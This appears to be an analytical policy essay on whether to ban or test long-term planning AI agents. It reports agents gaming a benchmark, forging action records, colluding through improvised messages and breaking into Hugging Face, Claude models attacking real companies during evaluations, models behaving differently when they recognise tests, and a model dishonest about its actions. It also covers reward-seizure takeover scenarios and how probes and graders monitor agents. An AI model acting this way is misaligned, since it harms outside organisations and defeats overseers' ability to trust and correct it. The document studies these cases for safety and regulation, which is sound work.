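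Engineers routinely learn about large structures by testing small ones. A steel beam bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so a hundred good results are evidence about the next beam. Safety tests work only on agents that cannot recognise a test. Results from those agents, however many, provide no evidence about how an agent that can recognise a test will behave.

The argument applies to tests of what an agent *would* do. It applies less to tests of what an agent *could* do, such as whether it can break into a computer, although an agent that recognises such a test might deliberately do badly. The 2024 rule therefore relies on an agent's capability and design instead of its conduct.

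The value of passing a safety test depends heavily on how agents develop the ability to recognise tests. Suppose for illustration, as in the previous section, that 2 per cent of capable long-term planners would seize their reward. Suppose also that a test catches every such agent that fails to recognise the test, and never flags a harmless one. The table gives the chance that an agent that passes is dangerous.

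| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises a test | After one pass | After ten passes, if each test is a fresh chance to fool it | After ten passes, if it recognises all of the tests or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | practically 0 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.002% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Examiners can compensate for a fairly perceptive agent by testing it more often if each test is an independent chance to catch it. If the same clue reveals every test to the agent, nine extra tests are worthless. Examiners can't tell from the pass rate alone which case they are facing. Cohen's argument describes the bottom row, and his critics have to hope that agents stay in the upper rows, or at least that someone will notice them moving down.

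### How often models recognise a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a joint study of a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information or quietly breaking a rule. In the researchers' tests, the method reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning also showed that they were aware of being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

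In the same study, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over a single experimental training run, without a new generation of model.

The measure relies on what a model writes while it reasons, so it misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. These cases matter most to Cohen's argument. The figure is better evidence of how test recognition is changing than of how common it is. It counts slightly against the most pessimistic version of his argument, because the ability to recognise tests was visible while it was still inconsistent. Developers who watch for it may therefore get some warning.

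The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, reached a similar conclusion. It found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, so the report is not wholly independent of it.

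The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI wanted developers to monitor throughout training whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI's guidelines also advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that punished incriminating thoughts would teach the model to leave them out, and developers would lose their best way to tell whether it had noticed the test.

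The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 noticed that they were in a test and studied it. They read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated judge would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had cheated. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had not set up any such check. METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

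To avoid detection, Cohen's agent has to know when nobody is watching. An agent that misunderstands the test may misbehave in front of examiners, but this helps them only as long as agents keep guessing wrong.

### When the test itself does the damage

The July incident began during a routine test of hacking skill. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a given piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the agents that misbehaved had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that around 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, so an agent assigned one of them could succeed only by cheating.

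While looking for ways to cheat, some agents found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained private database records and code. Around 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

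In Cohen's version of the dilemma, the examiner chooses whether to give an agent a real or a fake opportunity to escape. In July, the examiners at OpenAI thought they were running a contained exercise, but the agents found a real opportunity that no one there had offered them. A fake opportunity is harmless only if the containment has no gaps, and the agents that most need a safe test are also the best at finding gaps.

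Afterwards Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each case the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor had left the access open.

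The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then downloaded and ran. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
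- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had no connection to the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic sees some encouragement in the fact that its newest model behaved best, though it warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. It doesn't mention the problem shown by Mythos 5, which behaved badly because it mistakenly thought it was in a test, where nobody could get hurt. A test can therefore make an agent look safer than it is, if the agent behaves well for the examiner, or more dangerous, if the agent thinks its actions are harmless. An examiner who doesn't know what the agent believed can't tell which way to correct the result.

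Only six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself missed the first incident for about three months. METR points to a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, in which other companies' agents also improvised message boards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 cases in which big developers' AI agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results.

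### Reward seizure, cheating or a faulty test?

The July attack resembles what the reward-seizure argument predicts, in that the agents' main concern was the process that would score them. METR had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 wanted to obtain solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60 per cent, and METR interprets the attack as primarily an attempt to do so.

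These agents worked on swapping the target for an easier one, forging the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading instead of solving the tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They spent the following days trying to make it look legitimate to a judge that did not exist.

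Other evidence fits the theory badly. Reward seizure requires keeping people out of the way, but the agents paid little attention to people. METR found much reasoning about how to get past automated security checks but only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent mistook the resulting error for a sign that the server was busy and decided to wait.

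Several of the agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own score, to collect information for the others. Many of them thought they were already disqualified and so had little to lose, but the others also persuaded one that had a very large budget left. An agent that maximises its own reward has no reason to sacrifice its score for others. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour. It seems to fit Turner's account, in which training strengthens habits such as working hard, looking for loopholes and helping other agents, better than it fits an agent adding up its own future rewards.

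The July incident also fits poorly with Cohen's expectation that moderately advanced reward-maximisers would behave well to avoid a shutdown. The agents did moderate damage in a way that was bound to attract attention, and they lost their access. So they were either not long-term reward-maximisers or very bad at maximising reward. The incident does not refute or demonstrate his argument about stronger systems.

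Ordinary cheating explains more than reward seizure does. A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by another of the investigators, suggests that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that they talked to each other and influenced the evaluator because it helped. That motive is much less exotic, but it isn't very reassuring. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but most carried on. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. In METR's data, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

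Faulty test design clearly contributed too. OpenAI gave agents tasks that had no honest solution and ran them on shared infrastructure that could not keep them apart. Anthropic regards its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's aims and what people want from it. This seems mostly right for a model that believed false instructions, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept attacking it. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR.

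METR acknowledges several limits to its analysis. The investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read records that were often millions of words long, and found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they could not run the main model themselves. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, which one would need to know to decide whether these agents had learned to want reward.

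On this evidence, the July attack was large-scale cheating triggered by a badly built test, and most of Anthropic's cases were mistakes about what was real. Neither shows an agent trying to keep its reward for years. Both are strong evidence for the dangerous half of the testing dilemma, which doesn't depend on motive. A hospital that loses its records is no better off if the agent was chasing a benchmark score rather than pursuing long-term ambitions.

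### What a test would have to show

Cohen thinks that testing could be useful in principle. He told the Center for AI Policy that people should not build systems capable of escape if they "cannot run valid safety tests on" them. Anyone who wants to replace the ban with tests therefore has to explain what would make a test valid.

One answer is for developers to stay below the danger level by training a somewhat stronger agent, testing it, and going further only if the results are good. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned RL run. Meanwhile, it conducted smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

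Safety testing has had a real success. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at some commercial cost, after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead without asking permission. Cohen could reply that tests catch only the models that misbehave during tests. That's true, but such models still exist, so it would be odd to ignore the tests.

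For graded testing to replace a ban, its advocates would need to show that at every step the agent could not escape even if it tried, so that a bad result would do no harm. They would also need to show that the steps are small enough for testers to see the ability to recognise tests growing from one to the next. Neither has been established. After July, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and the company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own containment. The steps may also be too large, since the rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent took place within one training run, which is a smaller step than the one from each model to its successor.

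Another answer is to look inside the model. An agent can choose how to act in front of an examiner, but it may have much less control over the activity in its own network, and researchers can try to read its intentions from that activity using probes. Companies already use this technique for monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident through a system combining probes with AI reviewers, and the system raised the alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and the next incident may look different.

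Outside researchers are now trying to do better. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from within. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside the models, while a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months on four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
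2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim would do the most to resolve the dilemma. If examiners could reliably see an agent deciding to behave well because it was being watched, it would no longer matter that the agent had recognised the test.

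Proving that a safety test can detect hidden goals would require strong evidence. In one convincing design, one team would train a set of models, some with a hidden goal, and a second team would have to identify all the models with that goal without knowing how many there were. The models would have to be as capable as those the ban covers and include some that never write the goal down. Even success would leave a gap, because detectors learn from examples, and researchers would have only imitations of a highly capable agent that is quietly waiting to take over.

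OpenAI may also ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's findings before they are published. It may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

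### Safety cases as a substitute for prohibition

The most ambitious alternative to a ban shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must make a safety case before they can proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In a test, an examiner looks for something wrong with the system, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that everything important is right.

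On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier RL training run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", but acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

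The procedure includes some checks that can stop a training run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company is to pause every run that depends on that case. Thezvi doubted that even full implementation would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

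The arguments in the cases would matter more than the procedure. A developer can claim that its agent *could not* escape, or that it *would not* escape if it could. OpenAI currently relies heavily on the first claim during training. In its November account, the company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at the research stage, so it depends on security and sandboxing and trains frontier models without live internet access. That is sensible, but an argument from containment gets weaker as the agent gets stronger. It also stops applying when the developer releases the agent, because an agent that manages a company has to be able to do things like send email and sign contracts. The September guidelines apply only to RL training, so they do not cover released agents.

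A safety case that could replace the ban would therefore have to support the claim that the agent would decline a real opportunity to take control. For the reasons Cohen gives, its main evidence would have to be something other than good behaviour during tests. This could be, for example, a method of reading the agent's intentions that had passed the blind trial described above, or a theoretical result showing that agents of a given design have no incentive to seize their reward. Nobody has yet produced either for highly capable long-term planners.

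Another problem is that everyone who can veto a run in OpenAI's scheme works for the company that wants to complete it. A dissenting report will have little effect if its author's colleagues have learned to discount dissent. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies building the technology aren't being nearly careful enough.

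A government could fix that part by legally requiring a safety case before training begins and having a regulator judge it. If the regulator insisted on real evidence that an agent would not take control when given the chance, it would for now have to refuse every sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, just as the 2024 rule would. It would start approving them when the science improved, which is also when Cohen thinks the rules should loosen.

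The choice between a ban and a compulsory safety case depends mostly on how far one trusts the regulator to recognise a bad argument. Under a ban, an official only has to establish what kind of system a company is building and how capable it might be. With safety cases, the official has to find the flaw in every unsound one, and each is a long technical document from a company with far more experts and a great deal of money at stake.

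## Which systems the rules would cover

A ban on building needs a definition that an official can apply before the system exists. The 2024 definition, as quoted in a Center for AI Policy interview with Cohen, describes a long-term planning agent as an algorithm "designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A over plan B" if it expects plan A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition does not mention danger, so it also covers harmless programs, such as one that schedules the felling of a forest over eighty years and can only print a timetable.

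Cohen chose this class because nobody knows how to make the capable systems in it safe, and he accepts that the ban would stop some benign ones. Research into which agents would escape if given the chance could reduce that number, but he is not optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary and thinks it is too dangerous for governments to wait for one. He therefore considers it worse for the definition to miss a dangerous system than to cover a benign one. Developers' lawyers would look for gaps in every part of the definition.

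### "Algorithm" and "produce plans"

Almost all software is an algorithm, so the word "algorithm" excludes little besides people and their organisations. It is harder to say where one algorithm ends and the next begins. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a modern AI system as one or more neural networks, tools such as web search, and "scaffolding", the software that connects them. (Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.) A developer could claim that the network only writes text, the scaffolding only passes messages and the customer picks the goal, so no single algorithm meets the definition.

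Some engineers already separate planning from acting, for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), one model writes a numbered list of high-level steps for a task on a website. A separate executor agent follows the list and does all the clicking and typing, so it doesn't need to plan far ahead.

A statute could close this gap by treating all the software that jointly produces an action as one algorithm. Aguirre uses a similar boundary to count computation. He traces an output back through every computation that could have changed it, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. His method would treat the planner and executor as one system. It would also combine two companies' agents whenever one reads a web page that the other wrote, which is probably more than a regulator wants.

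The words "produce plans" clearly cover a system that writes its plan down. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, defines planning as turning a user's question and existing knowledge into a structured plan of subgoals or actions, and finds that these assistants increasingly plan before they act. But according to *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), the dominant approach to agent design has no planning stage. The model reasons before each action without predicting future states or making contingency plans, so its performance on long tasks depends entirely on training.

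On a literal reading, the definition would cover an assistant that writes out its strategy but exempt an agent that learned the same strategy in training. Developers could then escape the law by removing the written plan, the part human overseers can most easily read. Bengio and colleagues' broader sense of planning avoids this result because it includes a network that proposes a good move without any visible search. The official would then have to look at how developers trained a system to establish that it plans, because there may be no visible plan.

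### "Designed to"

These two words are probably the easiest to contest. They cover a system whose developers trained it for long-term success, even if it is bad at it, but not a system that became good at long-term planning by accident. Such accidents are common. Aguirre points out that GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text and did not predict or intend many of the abilities it acquired.

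Other descriptions refer to what a system can do. CHAI's summary of the 2024 article describes LTPAs as systems "capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about shutting agents down, defines agentic AI by its "technical capacity" to plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, and cites Kolt, one of the 2024 co-authors. A test of capacity would catch systems that develop long-term planning by accident, but nobody can apply it until the system exists. A ban on building such systems depends on a test that officials can apply in advance, which they can do by reading the design.

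*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats long-term planning as a matter of degree and uses "designed/trained" where the 2024 paper uses "designed". Adding "trained" is useful because training records show which results a company rewarded and over what period, whereas the company can always say that it designed a helpful assistant.

Other people can also add long-term planning to a model after its developer has finished training it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes AI agents that do research in an environment called the Station. The researchers instruct each agent to write a plan covering 60 ticks, the Station's unit of time, with goals, milestones, main experiments, a rough timetable and contingencies. The agent then copies the plan into its own standing instructions. The researchers may never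 have trained a model themselves, and may be using one that its developer didn't design for this kind of planning. A law against building long-term planners has to specify whether writing such instructions counts as building one.

### "Prefer" and "a given goal"

A system that lists five plans and leaves the choice to its user does not prefer any of them. A pure imitator doesn't prefer plans in the required sense either, because it picks the action a person would probably take, whether or not that action works best. Developers can exploit this by moving the preference out of the model, for example by having an imitator write a hundred plans and a small scoring program keep the best. Osogami lists this technique, called best-of-N sampling, among the ways to control an agent from outside its language model. The combined system chooses plans by their expected results, although neither part looks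 like a long-term planner.

The definition also requires the algorithm to *expect* one plan to work better. A chess engine calculates an explicit estimate for each move. A language model trained with policy gradients may have no identifiable estimate of this kind, because its training strengthened whatever preceded high scores. If "expect" requires an internal forecast, Turner's objection to the reward-seizure argument becomes a legal defence for most agents now on sale.

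In ordinary English, "a given goal" is one that somebody has supplied. Aguirre notes that the user supplies a chatbot's goal for each task, so a developer could argue that its model had no goal when it left the company. He adds that an AI system can also create goals that are only very indirectly related to its training, and nobody gave it those. In mathematics, "a given goal" means any goal one chooses to consider, which is probably what the authors, most of whom are scientists, meant. A court might not read it that way, so a statute should say "any goal".

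### "A long time horizon"

The definition sets no minimum length for a long horizon. It clearly excludes an agent that counts only rewards received within a few minutes and clearly includes one that plans a decade ahead. Most commercial agents are somewhere in between.

Legislators would first have to choose a unit for measuring planning horizons. A discount factor of 0.999 per step, for example, gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps, which is about 17 minutes if a step is a second and more than two and a half years if a step is a day. A limit in calendar time avoids that confusion but is too lenient on fast agents, since software can take many actions in an hour.

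A developer could also use short exercises to train an agent to plan over long periods. It might train the agent on one-hour business exercises and score each one with a program that estimates the firm's profit over the next ten years. The agent would learn to make choices that increase long-term profit, so the law would have to measure the period that the score reflects, regardless of how long the exercise lasts.

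Most of these gaps would close if the definition covered any combination of software whose training or search selects actions by how much they are expected to advance any goal over more than a stated period, whether or not the software writes down a plan. That wording would also cover warehouse-stocking software, so the rules would rely almost entirely on the capability threshold to exempt harmless systems. It would still not cover a long-term goal that a network acquired by accident.

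### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

Osogami, of IBM Research in Tokyo, proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes, regardless of its design or goals. An agent could take *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. If it has not finished after *T* actions, it could consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

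Osogami justifies this with a short formal argument. He assumes that an unknown function *g* gives every action sequence a danger score, that a sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less, and that adding one action never raises the score by more than 1. If every sequence of *T* − 1 actions scores −1 or less, then every sequence of *T* actions scores zero or less. He compares this with the reasoning behind limits on training computation, where a good record at one scale justifies moving to a slightly larger scale.

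A developer or deployer would file three things with a regulator:

1. The action space, a description of everything the agent may do by itself.
2. The autonomy limit, which is the longest permitted sequence, with an explanation of how the developer counts it.
3. Evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as past performance and validation tests.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment, and the limit could differ between types of agent. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects, such as calls to outside services or dealings with people, so an agent could reason without limit between actions. The count also depends on what is treated as one action, because a single permitted action might start a program that runs for a week. Osogami's answer is that an agent isn't fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety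 of single actions. That condition would be hard to meet for an agent that can run any code it writes.

The formal argument fails if allowing one more action can sharply raise the risk. Suppose the shortest workable plan for taking control of a company needs 5,000 actions. An agent limited to 4,999 can't complete the plan and has no reason to start it, so its record is clean, but one more action would make the plan possible. The argument requires the score to be at least 1 below the danger line, and a clean record can't establish that margin. Osogami acknowledges that his assumptions need empirical support and do not hold for every action space. For example, he would exclude actions such as launching a nuclear weapon, because a single one could be catastrophic.

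Raising the cap gradually helps only if regulators do it slowly. Going from 100 actions to 5,000 one action at a time, with a week of collecting evidence at each step, would take about 94 years. Regulators would almost certainly take bigger steps, and each bigger step relies on a stronger assumption about how smoothly risk grows. But the cap does block the 5,000-action plan until somebody raises it, and clumsier agents may misbehave before then. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy.

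If one agent passes its results to another, Osogami joins their actions into a single graph and applies the same rule to the graph's size. A central controller can keep the count, or the agents can report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, such as when one leaves a useful file on a public website and a stranger's agent builds on it. Even a single company can lose track of how its agents cooperate. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, which the company had not intended.

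Osogami raises a related objection to limits on inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. Many copies of an agent may attempt the same task independently, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one finds a dangerous loophole. His own limit has the same weakness. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the loophole, the chance that at least one of a thousand runs finds it is about 63 per cent, even if every run stays within that limit.

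### Boddy and Joseph's measure of agency

Another approach is to measure a system's agency, which Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose doing inside the language model. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person. Goal persistence is how doggedly it adapts its strategy when blocked. Boddy and Joseph offer these dimensions as a starting point.

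A language model represents its current situation as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe estimates one feature from a weighted sum of those numbers. Earlier researchers used probes to read and then change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same with agency, using controls they call "agency sliders". For each dimension of agency, a reader probe would estimate the current level and a control probe would supply a direction *v* in which to push the activations. The system would replace its activations *h* with *h* + *αv* and adjust *α* until the reader's score reached a target between −1 and 1.

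Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and ban the development or deployment of any system above a fixed limit. This approach has an advantage over the 2024 definition because a probe might detect a persistent goal that no developer designed. A probe would also be harder to fool than a test of behaviour.

This is still a hypothesis, since Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and say their approach needs testing across domains and types of agent. A legal ceiling would also need a unit that means the same thing in every model. They define a push of size 1 as one standard deviation of the reader's score on a set of calibration examples, but one standard deviation may represent very different amounts of persistence in different models.

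Anyone who holds the model can also change the slider settings. A model set to −0.5 could comply with a ceiling that it would break at 0.5, so a law against building such systems would have to consider the highest setting available. None of the dimensions measures the planning horizon. One agent might be very persistent for ten minutes, while another might wait patiently for ten years. Boddy and Joseph even suggest high persistence, for reliability, in agents that run critical infrastructure, as long as rigidity and independence stay low. Cohen would probably oppose using a persistent agent there.

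### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre locates the worst risk in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines a strong form of each and gives examples.

| Property | What makes it strong | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
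| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks nobody trained it for and learns new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing program MuZero | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts on the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across many tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The rules get stricter the more of the properties a system has. A system with one strong property needs no permission for training. If it has two, its developer must register with a national authority, and must have independent audits and an approved safety case before deployment. If it has all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Only systems above a fixed amount of computation are banned outright, so Aguirre's test is mostly a way to determine which systems need approval, unlike the 2024 definition, which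 describes systems that would be banned.

The phrase "can easily be made to" solves much of the problem with "designed to", because it also covers a passive model that a customer could turn into an agent in an afternoon. But the examples show how hard the phrase is to apply. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, yet he also writes that developers can turn language models into agents by wrapping them in other software. The two claims seem to be compatible because GPT-4 made a poor agent. He calculates that a task of 20 steps succeeds about half the time if each step is 97 per cent reliable, and 98 per cent of the time if each step is 99.9 per cent reliable. Better models are therefore more autonomous with the same wrapper, and a model that fell outside the rules at release could come under them once somebody improved the software around it.

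Aguirre's rule does not depend on how far ahead a system plans or what it is trying to achieve. He also worries about job losses, war and the concentration of power, which a highly capable system could worsen even if it planned only a short way ahead. Because the rule is so broad, the reward-seizure argument supports only part of it.

### The four tests compared

The table applies the tests to four systems, all assumed to be below Aguirre's limit on computation. The entries under Boddy and Joseph are guesses, since nobody has built their probes.

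| System | 2024 definition | Osogami | Boddy and Joseph | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Fits, if a game counts as long | Allowed, since its moves affect nothing outside the game | Does not apply, since the probes read language models | Strong in intelligence only, so free to train |
| Chatbot that only imitates human text | Does not fit | Allowed, since a person responds to each reply | Probably low on independence | Strong in generality and perhaps intelligence, so registration at most |
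| Language model with further RL on day-long coding tasks | Fits, if a day counts as long | Allowed up to its action limit, if single actions are safe | Probably high on independence and persistence | Probably strong in all three, so needs approval before training |
| Short-lived agents that pass work on | Fits only if the law treats the group as one algorithm | Counted together, unless they combine by chance | Each agent may score low, and the group has no activations to read | Strong in all three if judged as a group |

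The chess engine looks like a typical planner, but it threatens no one because it can only move pieces on a board. The 2024 definition therefore needs a capability threshold to exclude harmless planners. The chatbot is easy to classify only because it was trained purely by imitation. Commercial chatbots have also had at least some reinforcement learning, which makes them more like the coding model.

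Groups of short-lived agents are harder to classify. Suppose each agent works on a company's accounts for ten minutes, writes notes in a shared file and stops, and the next agent starts from those notes. The file may hold a plan that lasts for years, but whether any agent has a reason to care about those years depends on how the developer trained them. If the developer scores each agent only on its own ten minutes, the first has nothing to gain from preparing a takeover that the thousandth would complete. If the developer trains every agent on the whole group's profit for the year, the first learns to help the later ones. A regulator should therefore ask whether later results feed back into the training of earlier agents, which the length of each agent's run doesn't show.

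### The coding model

In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 "a kind of unholy hybrid" of imitation and fairly weak reinforcement learning. A developer could train such a model further on programming jobs that last a day, such as repairing a large piece of software. Hidden tests would score the work at the end of each job, and training would strengthen whatever the successful runs had in common.

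The developer can reasonably argue that it designed an assistant that learned mostly by copying people, that the model writes no plan, that the customer supplies the goal, and that the horizon is a single day. Most of this defence fails if the law classifies systems by how they were trained, because the developer chose a score and selected behaviour by its results over a whole day's work. The definition has no exemption for systems that learned mostly by imitation.

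Cohen explained why combining imitation with RL may be worse than using either alone. To predict human writing extremely well, a model might need abilities beyond any human's, but it would use them only to produce text of human quality. Retraining it for another objective might bring out those abilities. He wasn't sure how easy that would be, but called it "certainly plausible". A fairly small amount of RL could then turn a safe imitator into a capable planner, so a rule that ignored RL below a certain share of total training would be risky.

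A rule that counted any reinforcement learning (RL) would make every ordinary chatbot a candidate for restriction. A better test would compare the model with its imitation-only predecessor on tasks of a given length. If the predecessor finishes 5 per cent of day-long jobs and the retrained model finishes 70 per cent, RL produced most of the model's competence at that length, and the model is a planner with a horizon of at least a day. The developer would have to keep the earlier version and make a fair effort to get good work out of it, since poor instructions would exaggerate the difference.

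Whether a day is long enough to be dangerous depends partly on when the developer gives the reward. In the earlier model of seizure, which gave reward at every step, a one-day agent with an honest score of 0.8 and a 90 per cent chance of success would have to take control in under 2 hours and 40 minutes to earn more than it would by working honestly. The coding model gets a single score at the end, so it loses nothing by taking all day. Cheating is then the better plan whenever its chance of success exceeds the score that honest work would earn.

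The same arrangement limits the agent's incentives. Because it needs to control the score only until the tests have run, it has a reason to forge test results and hide the forgery until evening, but no reason to lock its owners out for ten years. Forged results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the agent's code, but protecting the tests would address them more directly than banning LTPAs.

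However, the horizon may not stay at one day. Training on longer jobs gives a network practice at working out distant consequences, which might make it more likely to learn goals that outlast its training episodes. Operators can also extend the horizon on purpose. The Station's researchers ask whether an agent has a long-term plan or merely reacts to results "like an assistant responding to a user", and they regard merely reacting as a weakness. Anyone who uses a one-day coding model on a one-year project will see the same weakness.

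Instructing a model to follow a year-long plan differs from training it on a year of reward. A model that follows such a plan may only be doing what a diligent human employee would do, and it gets no reward for succeeding. The argument that a model would try to seize control of its reward applies much more strongly once a developer scores the year's results and trains the model on them. A law against building long-horizon agents could reasonably allow the instruction and forbid the training, although the instructed model may already be persistent enough to cause harm.

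Cohen's statements differ on whether the ban would cover the coding model. He told the interviewer that it should cover systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals", which would probably exclude the model. He also said the law should forbid giving algorithms that would produce "arbitrarily competent plans" enough computation to make escape possible. That rule, which sets no time horizon, would cover the model once it was powerful enough.

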